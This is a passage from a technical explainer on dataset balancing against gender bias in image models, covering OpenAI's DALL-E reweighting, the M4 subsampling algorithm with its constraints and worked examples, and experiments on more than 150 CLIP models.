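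A classifier that is too weak also fails. If it cannot tell the datasets apart, it gives every image a weight of 1. A linear probe may miss combinations as well, because it computes the odds by multiplying separate factors for the features in CLIP's vector. If gender and occupation are separate features, a picture of a female executive gets one factor for women and another for executives, even if the filter removed female executives at an especially high rate. The method could then restore the number of women without restoring the number of female executives.

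Choi and colleagues divided CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, into a large set with 90% women and a reference set with equal numbers of men and women. The two sets contained different photographs, but their only systematic difference was the share of each gender, so even the best possible classifier could use only gender as a clue to which set a photograph came from. They therefore did not need to restrict their classifier.

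Choi and colleagues' experiment also shows that reweighting can do more than undo a filter, because it moves the data towards whatever reference set the developer supplies. With the balanced reference, reweighting reduced the gender skew of the generated faces by 49.3% on average compared with equal weights. When the large set had 80% women, the reduction was 23.9%. Image quality fell slightly. They add that other features can become less varied, because the model learns the scarce group from fewer photographs. Reweighting also cannot create missing pictures, so if a filter removes every picture of women in swimwear, giving more weight to pictures of women in suits will not replace them.

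### What the reweighting achieved

OpenAI fine-tuned the model it had already trained on filtered data, using the new weights for the training examples. On the examples where the team had earlier noticed bias, the model's output became much more like the unfiltered model's.

The team then repeated the keyword count, weighting each caption by its image's weight. Compared with the unfiltered data, the drop in frequency for "woman" shrank from 14% to about 1%, and the 6% drop for "man" became a rise of about 1%. (One sentence in OpenAI's post swaps the two words; The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them in this order.) Filtering alone had reduced the frequency of "woman" relative to "man" by about 8.5%; with reweighting, the reduction was about 2%. Most of the other keywords also moved closer to their original frequencies.

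The keyword test is somewhat independent of the classifier, because the classifier had seen only images and the test uses only text. But it measures the weighted data, not the model. It also misses women whose captions do not mention their gender, and Seshadri and colleagues found that such captions are common. Finally, the total for "woman" measures representation, whereas the "a ceo" result was about an association.

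The only evidence about the model itself is the comparison on known examples, for which OpenAI gave no numbers. It did not report results for a control model given the same amount of further training without reweighting, or for a model trained with reweighting from the start. It also did not say whether reweighting affected image quality, although it had human raters compare models when it tested removing duplicate images from the same dataset.

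OpenAI aimed only to restore the pre-filter distribution, and called fixing biases in the original dataset a "difficult sociotechnical task" outside the scope of its work. A model perfectly corrected for the filter's effects would therefore still have drawn mostly men for "a ceo".

### Later changes at OpenAI: prompts and milder filters

Later in 2022, OpenAI announced a system-level technique that takes effect when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population, a much more ambitious target than the pre-filter distribution. Users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but without the starting figure, this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

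The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images for this model and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, which enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. This is a more direct remedy than reweighting because it keeps more pictures of women instead of giving more weight to those that survive filtering. But OpenAI published no figures for the effect, and a milder filter cannot help where sexualised pictures of women really are more common.

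DALL·E 3 also relied on prompts. ChatGPT rewrote vague requests to specify more diverse people. This sometimes went wrong, as when a request for tiny potato kings came back with a Filipino man and a white woman among the potato citizens. Such rewriting changes what users see but not the associations inside the image model.

Whether DALL·E 3 favoured men or women depends on the prompts. In 2023 OpenAI reported, based partly on what early users had requested, that DALL·E 3 tended to show people who were White, young and female. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reported that 86% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were men when the prompt was for a single person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". The newer 4o image generator drew 79% men on the same prompts. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, and for more than half of the single-person prompts, all the people 4o drew were of one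 gender. Its images of groups were much more even, with 56% men.

In the same document, OpenAI planned, as future work, to put "more diverse examples into the post-training mixture", meaning the data used after pretraining. This plan is the closest that OpenAI's later reports come to data balancing.

Reports on newer image models do not describe demographic balancing of the pretraining data:

- Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) lists safety filtering, removal of duplicates, synthetic captions and data analysis. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* names diverse synthetic captions, intended to help the model represent "a wide variety of concepts".
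- AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, reports a gender disparity below 5% in each of 14 occupations, including CEO. It names curated training data, fine-tuning and filters among its means of control, but does not attribute this result to any of them.
- OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports no demographic evaluation. Neither does OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), although it mentions safety classifiers that remove explicit content from the training data, the kind of step that caused the skew in 2022.

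In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026), outside researchers tested GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 on prompts about software engineers and found that both still drew more diverse people in teams than alone. GPT Image 2's pictures of teams did not significantly favor men, and Imagen 4's favored them modestly, much less than its pictures of one person did. A test with only group prompts could therefore miss most of the skew that OpenAI first noticed with the prompt "a ceo".

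## An algorithm for choosing which pairs to keep: Multi-Modal Moment Matching

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote the Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4) algorithm for their CLIP experiments. The developer specifies the groups, the share each should have, and the labels that should be independent of them. M4 then calculates the probability of keeping each image-text pair in the training data. Unlike OpenAI's reweighting, it doesn't need a reference dataset that already has the desired mix of people. The "moments" in the name are averages that measure how often a group appears and how often it appears together with a label.

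### Labels from the image and from the caption

M4 requires gender and occupation labels for every pair. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues extract them from the image with a classifier and from the caption with regular expressions (text-search patterns). Each source provides some labels that the other misses. For a picture captioned "female judge sentencing", only the caption gave the gender and the occupation, while the image classifier alone detected a woman and a sport in a picture captioned "archery bow and arrow aim". The two can also conflict, as when the classifier labelled someone a woman and the caption described "a male doctor".

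The obvious way to combine the sources is to count an attribute as present if either one finds it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use eight invented examples to show how this can hide a skew. A 1 means that the source found the gender or occupation in question:

| Example | Gender, image | Occupation, image | Gender, caption | Occupation, caption | Gender, either | Occupation, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
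| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two columns, the occupation appears in two of the four examples with the gender and in two of the four without it, so the correlation is zero. In the image columns, the occupation appears in two of the four examples with the gender and in none of the others, a correlation of 0.58. In the caption columns, the occupation and the gender never appear together, a correlation of −0.6. These opposite skews cancel when the labels are merged, but CLIP's image and text encoders would each still learn from skewed data.

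M4 therefore keeps the image and caption labels separate and concatenates them. The gender labels are "man in image", "woman in image", "man in caption" and "woman in caption", and the list of occupations is doubled in the same way. The algorithm then removes the correlation between every gender label and every occupation label, including across sources, such as between gender in the image and occupation in the caption.

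Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe this as a stronger guarantee than balancing the merged labels. That would be true if the gender labels taken together were independent of the occupation labels, but M4 only compares one gender label with one occupation label at a time. Suppose "woman" appears in half the images and, independently, in half the captions, and an occupation appears exactly when either the image or the caption has "woman" but not both. The occupation is then uncorrelated with each gender label, yet it occurs in two-thirds of the examples where at least one has "woman" and in none of the rest. This example is contrived, but a developer who also needs the merged labels to be balanced should add them to the lists.

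M4 also treats the labels as correct. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2020) shows that this can make a selection less fair than not balancing at all. Mehrotra and Celis simulated choosing 100 of 500 candidates, with about 40% of the "minority" labels wrong but only 10% of the "majority" labels. On a fairness score where 1 is best, choosing without regard to group scored about 0.81. Requiring equal numbers according to the labels lowered the score to below 0.70, because many of the candidates labeled as minority belonged to the majority. Methods that used the probability of each label instead scored above 0.92. When Mehrotra and Celis used a real gender classifier on image-search results for 41 stereotyped occupations, however, even the methods that ignored its errors did better than no balancing.

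### Two constraints on the weights

Let $q$ be the weight of a pair, $s_k$ its value (0 or 1) for group label $k$, $\pi_k$ the target share for that label, and $y_r$ its value for occupation label $r$. The weights should satisfy two constraints for every $k$ and $r$:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\right|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\right|\le\epsilon_D.$$

The first constraint limits representation bias, and with a tolerance $\epsilon_R$ of zero, it requires the weighted share of group $k$ to equal $\pi_k$. The second constraint limits association bias. When the first holds exactly, $\pi_k$ is the weighted average of $s_k$, so the second expression is the weighted covariance of $s_k$ and $y_r$ multiplied by the average weight.

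Zero covariance does not generally mean that two variables are independent. If $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $y=x^2$, the covariance is zero although $x$ determines $y$ completely. For variables that can only be 0 or 1, however, zero covariance is enough. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in the group, $a$ the rate of the label inside the group and $b$ its rate outside. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,y)=\mathbb{E}[sy]-\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[y]=pa-p\,\big(pa+(1-p)b\big)=p(1-p)(a-b).$$

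Unless the group contains nobody or everybody, this is zero only if $a=b$, which means that there is no association bias.

The formula also shows why the tolerance matters for rare occupations. If half of the pairs belong to the group, the covariance is a quarter of the gap $a-b$, so a tolerance of 0.001 allows a gap of about 0.4 percentage points. The gap for pilots in the earlier example was smaller, so M4 could leave that four-to-one stereotype unchanged.

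The target $\pi_k$ is a share of all pairs, including those that show nobody. In one test, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set it to 12% for each gender and 1% for each age group. The pairs that show nobody also affect the second constraint, because M4 compares pairs labelled "man" with all other pairs, and does the same for "woman". Both comparisons are equal only if the occupation is as common among pairs with neither label as it is among men and women. A developer who only wants to equalise men and women could avoid this requirement by running M4 on just the pairs with a gender label.

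### The objective and the update

Many sets of weights may satisfy the constraints. M4 chooses the one that minimises

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[u\,(q-\eta)^2\right]+V\left(\sum_k \ell^R_k+\sum_{k,r}\ell^D_{k,r}\right)\quad\text{with}\quad\mathbb{E}[q]=\eta,\;\;0\le q\le Q.$$

The sampling rate $\eta$ is the fraction of the data to keep. The first term keeps each weight close to this rate, so that M4 changes the data no more than necessary. The cap $Q$ is 1 for subsampling, where the weight is a probability, and can be higher for reweighting. Each $\ell$ is the amount by which a constraint exceeds its tolerance, and $V$ sets how heavily M4 penalises these violations. M4 allows violations because it may be impossible to satisfy all the constraints at once.

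The utility $u$ lets a developer favour useful pairs, such as those with good captions, but only to a limited extent. A high $u$ keeps a pair's weight closer to $\eta$, which protects a good pair from being dropped but also makes it harder to raise its weight above the average.

To find the weights, M4 gives each constraint a multiplier, a number that rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it is satisfied. Every absolute value counts as two constraints, an upper and a lower limit. With $m$ group labels and $c$ occupation labels, this makes $2m(c+1)$ multipliers, which form the vector $v$. One more multiplier, $\mu$, controls the average weight. All of them start at zero. For each pair, the algorithm does the following:

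1. Calculate the bias vector $a$, which records how the pair contributes to each constraint. It contains $(s_k-\pi_k)y_r-\epsilon_D$ and $-(s_k-\pi_k)y_r-\epsilon_D$ for every combination of labels, then $(s_k-\pi_k)-\epsilon_R$ and $-(s_k-\pi_k)-\epsilon_R$ for every group.
2. Calculate the weight
$$q=\min\left\{Q,\;\max\left\{0,\;\eta-\frac{v\cdot a+\mu}{u}\right\}\right\}.$$
3. Replace $v$ with $v+\tau\frac{q}{\eta}a$, where $\tau$ is the step size, and then move any entry outside the range from 0 to $V$ to the nearest end of it.
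4. Replace $\mu$ with $\mu+\tau\left(\frac{q}{\eta}-1\right)$.

(Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write the limits in step 2 as two correction terms, which give the same result.)

A small example has one gender label, "man", with a target of 50%, and one occupation, "engineer". The tolerances are zero, $u=1$, $\eta=0.8$ and $\tau=0.1$. The first pair shows a male engineer, so $a=(0.5,-0.5,0.5,-0.5)$. The multipliers are all zero, so the pair's weight is 0.8. Step 3 then changes $v$ to $(0.05,0,0.05,0)$, with the two negative entries raised to zero, and $\mu$ stays at zero. If the next pair also showed a male engineer, its weight would be $0.8-0.05=0.75$. A pair showing a woman who is not an engineer would get 0.825. As more pairs go through, the multipliers settle at values that balance the whole dataset.

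The developer then fixes the multipliers and applies the formula in step 2 to every pair, keeping each with probability $q$. Each pair's weight depends only on its own labels and utility, so many machines can process billions of pairs in parallel.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the best solution of the objective. If the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ pairs, the remaining error is at most of the order of

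$$\left(\frac{Qmc}{\eta}\right)^2\frac{\log t}{\sqrt t}.$$

They conclude that M4 needs at most on the order of $(Qmc/\eta)^4$ examples, and call this fast because $m$ and $c$ are usually small. But with four gender labels, 100 occupation labels, $Q=1$ and $\eta=0.9$, the bound is about 39 billion examples, multiplied by an unknown constant. This is the worst case, and M4 may need far fewer examples in practice.

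A test on real data is more reassuring. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used M4 to balance gender and age while removing the correlations of gender with occupation and with age, and it reduced both kinds of bias together. They used merged labels here rather than concatenated ones. In their CLIP experiments, they set $\eta$ to 90%, the highest rate at which the constraints could be satisfied.

### Why the weights are fractions

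Subsampling keeps or drops each pair, which amounts to giving it a weight of 1 or 0. Finding such weights directly would be easy with one gender label and one occupation, because there are only four kinds of picture and one only has to decide how many of each to keep. But each further label can double the number of kinds, so with dozens of overlapping labels there are too many to consider separately.

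For the general case, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite Mehrotra and Celis, who proved that exact selection under such constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. One of their proofs treats each point in a network as an item to select, and each sufficiently large cluster of mutually connected points as a group from which at most one item may be chosen. An algorithm that could quickly find a selection within these limits, even if allowed to exceed them by a fixed number of items per group, could also find large sets of unconnected points, a problem already known to be NP-hard. If group membership is known only as a probability, selection is hard even with two groups, because meeting the targets exactly is then as difficult as finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

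Allowing any weight between 0 and 1 removes this difficulty by making the problem convex, so the updates cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. But the constraints then hold only on average over the random draws that decide which pairs stay, and any particular draw will miss the targets slightly.

Mehrotra and Celis also relax the problem, but solve it as a linear program. For one attribute, such as gender, their solution has no more fractional weights than groups, so rounding affects only a few items. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider linear programs too computationally demanding for web-scale data. Their squared term gives the same weight to all pairs with the same labels and utility, so many more pairs are kept or dropped at random. The resulting errors are proportionally tiny for a label with millions of pairs, but can matter for one with only a few dozen.

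### Balancing the 1,000 pictures

The 1,000 pictures of men and women from the beginning can serve as a test case. Every picture shows one person, so the target for each gender is 50%. With $\eta=0.8$, weights of at most 1 and no tolerance, M4 has only one solution:

| Pictures | In the data | Weight | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 120 | 1/6 | 20 |
| Other men | 480 | 19/24 | 380 |
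| Female engineers | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Other women | 380 | 1 | 380 |

A sampling rate of 0.8 leaves 800 pictures, and half of them must show women. Only 400 pictures show women, so all of them stay. The second constraint requires as many male engineers as female ones, so 20 of the 120 male engineers remain. The other 380 men must come from the 480 who are not engineers. The squared term makes the weights equal within each kind of picture.

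This agrees with the weight formula. The multipliers $v=(1.25,0,0.25,0)$ and $\mu=-7/60$ give a male engineer a weight of $0.8-0.75+7/60=1/6$. For a female engineer the formula gives about 1.67, which the cap reduces to 1. In this example, $V$ must be at least 1.25. Otherwise the first multiplier could not reach the value it needs, and part of the association bias would remain.

After balancing, half of the 800 pictures show men, and 5% of each gender are engineers, so both biases are zero. But only 40 of the original 140 pictures of engineers are left. Engineers made up 14% of the data but half of the 200 pictures that M4 dropped. The constraints require the share of engineers to be equal for men and women but don't set its level, and here it ends up at the lower of the two original shares.

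Changing the sampling rate would not keep more engineers, because as long as no weight exceeds 1, the sample can include at most 20 women engineers and therefore at most 20 men. When the two genders have equal targets, an occupation can keep at most twice as many pictures as there are of its less common gender. If a dataset contained 1,000 male mechanics and 10 female ones, at most 20 pictures of mechanics would remain. Such losses can be hard to see in the overall sampling rate, because most web images, including most of those in LAION-400M, show no people.

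Chance adds some error in a set this small. M4 keeps 20 male engineers on average, but a single draw would usually keep between 12 and 28, so the engineer rate among men could easily be 3% or 7% instead of 5%. A dataset a million times larger would have about 20 million male engineers, give or take a few thousand.

Reweighting with a higher cap would preserve more of the engineers. If weights can go up to 2 and average 1, the objective gives each female engineer a weight of about 1.87 and each male engineer 0.31. Engineers then account for 7.5% of the total weight, about half their original share, and the model still has only 20 pictures of female engineers to learn from.

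### A comparison on tabular data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tested M4 on two standard tabular datasets, with sex as the only sensitive attribute. They trained small neural networks on Adult (48,842 records) to predict whether a person has a high income, and on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients to predict who will default. The comparison covered methods that intervene before, during or after training.

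M4 was compared with two other methods that change the data before training. The correlation remover from Fairlearn, a software library for fairness methods, transforms the input columns so that they no longer correlate with the sensitive column. R2B, introduced in *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets* (Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo, 2022), changes the outcome labels instead of selecting records. It looks for labels that have equal averages across groups and are as close as possible to the originals.

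The method applied during training comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). It turns fair classification into a sequence of ordinary classification problems in which some errors are weighted more heavily than others, then combines the solutions into a classifier that makes some of its decisions at random.

The threshold optimizer and the newer randomised threshold optimizer both adjust the predictions of a trained model. The randomised version, from *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* by Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), gives each group its own threshold for a positive decision and randomises decisions near that threshold. It learns the thresholds with updates much like M4's, including multipliers that cannot fall below zero.

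In the results, the gap is the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points:

| Method | When it intervenes | Adult: gap | Adult: error | Credit: gap | Credit: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.6 | 14.5% | 2.1 | 17.5% |
| M4 | Before training | 9.1 | 15.6% | 1.2 | 17.9% |
| R2B | Before training | 8.3 | 15.4% | 0.9 | 28.8% |
| Correlation remover | Before training | 18.9 | 14.7% | 0.8 | 19.6% |
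| Reductions | During training | 1.0 | 16.4% | 1.4 | 17.9% |
| Threshold optimizer | After training | 0.9 | 19.9% | 0.7 | 18.3% |
| Randomised threshold optimizer | After training | 0.8 | 16.9% | 3.3 | 20.7% |

On Adult, M4 halved the gap and raised the error by 1.1 percentage points. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe this as mitigating bias without affecting the model's quality, which slightly overstates the result. R2B did slightly better on both measures, but on the credit data it raised the error by more than 11 points, while M4 raised it by 0.4.

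The correlation remover had no effect on the gap on Adult, likely because its guarantee covers only linear relationships. Many columns in such tables have more than two values, so zero correlation does not make them independent of sex, and a neural network can use any relationship that remains. According to Fairlearn, the method should work best with linear models.

The methods applied during or after training nearly closed the gap on Adult, and the reductions approach did so with an error only 0.8 points higher than M4's. These methods control the predictions directly, while M4 controls only the training data, and a classifier trained on balanced records can still treat the sexes differently. The credit data are less informative because the initial gap was only 2.1 points. All methods ran with their default settings, so tuning might change the ranking.

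The methods that did better than M4 on Adult would not be easy to substitute for it in CLIP pretraining. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic point out that the reductions approach has to retrain the model many times, which can take a prohibitive amount of compute for a large neural network. Their own method avoids retraining, but it needs each person's group at prediction time. It also adjusts decisions for a known outcome, while CLIP's users write their own labels. M4 runs once, before training, and can handle many overlapping groups and labels. The tabular test did not measure that ability because each table had only one outcome and one sensitive attribute.

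## Balanced against unbalanced data in more than 150 CLIP models

M4 can produce a dataset in which gender and occupation are uncorrelated, but a CLIP model trained on it might still associate them. To measure how much balancing helps, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same data. Unlike the LAION studies, this was a controlled experiment. The researchers kept the architecture, settings and number of training examples the same, so a consistent difference in bias should come from the change in the data.

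### Three versions of the data

The image-text pairs came from WebLI, Google's private collection of about 10 billion web images with their alt-text. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used an English-only subset and compared three versions of it:

- the original data, without balancing;
- a balanced version, in which M4 equalised the shares of perceived men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation;
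- a version balanced with proxies, in which M4 also removed the correlation between gender and 42 other items, such as "briefcase", "tools" and "car".

The researchers included proxies because a model can learn a stereotype indirectly. Even if M4 makes pilots equally common among men and women, CLIP may still associate pilots with men if machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data, because a cockpit looks like a machine. The researchers asked a large language model for items that might link gender to an occupation. Its answers included "bench" for judges and "book" for authors, and the list also includes "handcuff", "scrubs", "sewing" and "toothbrush". These are therefore plausible links, not ones found by counting which objects in WebLI appear more often with men or with women.

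The image and text encoders had about 30 million or 100 million parameters each and produced vectors of 384 or 768 numbers. The team trained each setting three times from different random starting points. Most of the models cut an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. For the key findings, the team also trained models with 16 by 16 patches, which divide an image into four times as many pieces. Each model was trained on one billion image-text pairs, and some comparisons also cover training on 100 million. A typical run took 1.3 days on 64 of Google's TPU v2 chips.

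Balancing removed about 10% of the pairs, so the models trained on balanced data had to see some pairs twice to reach the same total. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do not expect this to matter, because earlier work found that a repeated example is about as useful as a new one while a model is still improving.

### Balanced data first or last

A developer with an existing model would like to know whether it is enough to balance the data near the end of training. To test this, the team split training into two stages and switched from one version of the data to the other after 10% or 90% of the pairs. Together with the models that kept to one version throughout, this gives six schedules:

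| First stage | Second stage | Total share of balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Original data throughout | – | 0% |
| Balanced, 10% | Original, 90% | 10% |
| Original, 90% | Balanced, 10% | 10% |
| Balanced, 90% | Original, 10% | 90% |
| Original, 10% | Balanced, 90% | 90% |
| Balanced data throughout | – | 100% |

This design separates the effect of the amount of balanced data from the effect of its position in training. One model gets 100 million balanced pairs at the start of training and another gets the same number at the end. If their biases differ, the order matters, and otherwise only the total does.

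### Representation bias

To measure representation bias, the team gave each model 8,000 random ImageNet pictures and the captions "man" and "woman", then averaged the difference between the two captions' probabilities. If a model assigns 0.6 to "man" and 0.4 to "woman" on average, the difference is 0.2, and its representation bias under the formal definition is half that, 0.1.

Both balanced versions brought the average closer to zero. Training on more of the original data did not. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in graphs, but it gives the results of significance tests as numbers. The tests compared matching models that differed in their training data. They used Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and calculates how often chance alone would favour one side so strongly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report these p-values for the two kinds of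 bias:

| Comparison | Representation, 100M pairs | Representation, 1B pairs | Association, 100M pairs | Association, 1B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced vs original | 0.008 | 0.039 | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁶ |
| With proxies vs original | 0.008 | 0.008 | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁶ |
| With proxies vs balanced | 0.461 | 0.742 | 0.056 | below 10⁻⁴ |

The p-values for representation bias match those of an exact test on eight pairs of results. With eight pairs, the lowest possible value is $2/2^8$, or about 0.008, which occurs only when all eight differences have the same sign. If the paper used such a test, the version with proxies, which has this value, did better than the original data in every comparison. The value of 0.039 for plain balancing would mean that it did slightly worse than the original data in one or two comparisons.

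One of the paper's main findings is that proxies mitigate representation bias, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues see the clearest benefit in models with large vectors and more training data. The direct comparison gives little support for this, because the difference between balancing with and without proxies could easily be due to chance (p = 0.461 and 0.742). But a modest benefit could also go undetected in so few comparisons.

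The measure can also miss stereotypes about particular objects. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that CLIP associates ties, cars and tools with men. If a model favoured "man" for cars and equally strongly favoured "woman" for flowers, the two preferences would cancel out in the average. An average near zero rules out a general preference for one gender, but not strong preferences for certain kinds of picture.

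### Association bias and the effect of proxies

The team measured association bias on the faces in FairFace and UTKFace and on scenes from MIAP that show people of only one perceived gender. For each occupation, the model had to choose between the occupation's name and an empty caption. With $p(y\mid\text{man})$ for the average probability of occupation $y$ over pictures of men, $p(y\mid\text{woman})$ for the same average over pictures of women, and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the list of occupations, the score is

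$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\left|p(y\mid\text{man})-p(y\mid\text{woman})\right|.$$

The absolute value prevents a male-leaning occupation from cancelling out a female-leaning one. But the score averages the differences, which makes it more lenient than the formal definition, which takes the largest. A model with a gap of 30 points for nurses and no gap for 29 other occupations would score 1 point.

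A close-up of a face contains almost no evidence about a person's job, so a gap on FairFace or UTKFace is almost entirely stereotype. A MIAP scene may include a uniform or a workshop, in which case part of the gap may come from correctly recognising what people do. MIAP's advantage is that its images are closer to those CLIP's users have.

Both balanced versions reduced association bias on these tests. With the original data, longer training increased the bias, probably because the model had more time to learn the skew. The p-values are far below the lowest possible with eight comparisons, so the statistical test must count each model several times, presumably once per test set. Results from the same model are not independent, so the p-values somewhat overstate the certainty, though hardly enough to cast doubt on the direction of the effect.

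Adding proxies made the reduction smaller, although the reason for including them was to stop gender from influencing occupations through other objects. The difference between the two balanced versions was borderline at 100 million pairs and clear at one billion.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think that the added constraints probably compete with the original ones. When M4 cannot satisfy all of them at once, it allows some violations, and each new proxy may leave slightly more correlation between gender and occupation. The paper does not report the remaining correlation in the two balanced versions, which would be an easy way to check this. The explanation also fits poorly with the sampling rate, which the team chose so that the constraints could be satisfied. Their causal analysis allows another explanation, that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can strengthen a link instead of weakening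 it.

### What a late switch changes

Representation bias depended most on the data a model was trained on last. Switching from the original data to balanced data for the final 10% of training heavily changed a model's preference between "man" and "woman". When a model was trained on balanced data for the first 90%, a final 10% on the original data largely undid the effect.

Association bias changed more slowly. It depended on the total time a model trained on balanced data, and little on whether that time came first or last. Using balanced data for the last ten percent of training therefore removed only a small part of the bias.

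Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do not explain this contrast. One plausible reason is that the test of representation bias uses only two captions, so a small shift in the vectors for "man" and "woman" can change the answer for all 8,000 pictures. Association bias involves a separate caption for each occupation, and the model has to revise how it links each one to the visual features that men or women share.

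They conclude that fine-tuning on balanced data is effective against representation bias but less so against association bias, and they recommend using balanced data from the start. Training a biased model a little longer on balanced data may produce one that shows no preference for men or women when given a picture of a kettle but still associates nurses with women. Fine-tuning a balanced model on unbalanced pictures may quickly bring back the general preference for men.

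The fine-tuning here was more intensive than usual. The final 10% of training was 100 million pairs, or about 6,100 steps with batches of 16,384. According to the published settings, the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was still about 30% of its maximum at that point. In SigLIP 2, by comparison, Tschannen and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest models at a hundredth of the main training rate, though for four billion examples. A short fine-tuning run at a low rate might correct representation bias less completely than the experiment suggests.

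### Whether the models still recognise gender

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether balancing had reduced bias simply by making the models worse at telling men from women. They had the models classify the people in FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP with the captions "man" and "woman", and found no significant difference in performance between the three versions of the data (p above 0.05).

The test found no significant difference, but that does not prove that the ability to recognize gender was unchanged, and the test covers only the two most common words for gender. Still, a model that could no longer recognize gender would have done badly on it. The reduction in bias must therefore come mainly from weaker associations between gender and other things.

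### Better classification, worse retrieval

Balancing improved classification on average and worsened retrieval, and both effects were statistically significant, with p below 10⁻⁵. The paper gives exact figures for one kind of classification, in which a simple classifier learns each category from ten labelled pictures, using the vectors from CLIP's image encoder. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, for models with 16-pixel patches:

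| Test | Content | Original | Balanced | With proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Mostly objects and animals | 50.4 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| Colorectal | Tissue samples | 75.7 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Cars | Car models | 77.5 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Birds | Bird species | 46.8 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| UC Merced | Aerial views of land use | 91.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures, 100 categories | 57.8 | 57.4 | 57.2 |
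| DTD | Textures | 66.9 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| Caltech | Objects | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Pets | Cat and dog breeds | 71.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

Seven of the nine scores rose with either kind of balancing. The average rose from 69.7% to 70.2% with plain balancing and to 70.1% with proxies. The gains are small, and the largest are for cars and pets. Zero-shot classification also improved on average, but retrieval on COCO and Flickr30K got worse, both from image to caption and from caption to image. The paper shows the sizes of these changes in graphs.

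To find out why removing gender stereotypes helped a model recognise dog breeds, the team compared the data before and after balancing. The text visible in the images, the length, vocabulary and parts of speech of the captions, and the similarity between image and caption barely changed. The objects in the images changed more. The automatic detector OWL-ViT applied the label "adult" about 25% less often after balancing.

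Balancing had removed only about 10% of all pairs, so it cut pictures of people much more heavily than other pictures. This is probably because subsampling has to drop pictures of the more common gender but keeps most pictures without people. Because each model trains on a fixed number of pairs, pictures of other things, such as cars or dogs, replace the dropped pictures of people.

The tests differ in how much this helps or hurts. Most ImageNet pictures have no label related to people, whereas about 40% of COCO images have captions that mention them. The 40% is approximate because it comes from a search for 24 keywords. The search wrongly counts some captions about animals. The paper's examples include a cat that "grooms itself" (matched by "groom") and "A dog and a cat share a moment" (matched by "mom"). The search also misses some captions that identify people only by an activity, such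 as "surfer", because "player" is its only keyword of that kind.

To test their explanation, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained new models without using M4. Instead, they randomly dropped pairs that had a person in the image or the caption. As they dropped more of these pairs, the models did better on ImageNet and worse at retrieval on COCO and Flickr30K, averaged over three runs. Removing these pairs is therefore enough to produce the pattern, whether or not the remaining data are balanced.

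A developer could get the same gain on ImageNet by dropping pictures of people at random, so the gain should not be credited to fairer data. A method that balanced the groups without reducing the number of people in the data might avoid the loss in retrieval. That loss probably falls mainly on pictures of people, though the team did not score these separately. They recommend that developers test balanced models both on tasks that involve people, such as describing actions, and on tasks that do not.

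The same models could have served as a control for the bias results, but the team reported only their accuracy. Balancing gender in the data also reduced the number of people in it. If a model trained on fewer but unbalanced people also had less bias, some of the apparent benefit of balancing would come from the smaller number of people. That is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. The version with proxies reduced association bias less than plain balancing, which suggests that the constraints themselves make a difference.

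### Neutral wording in captions

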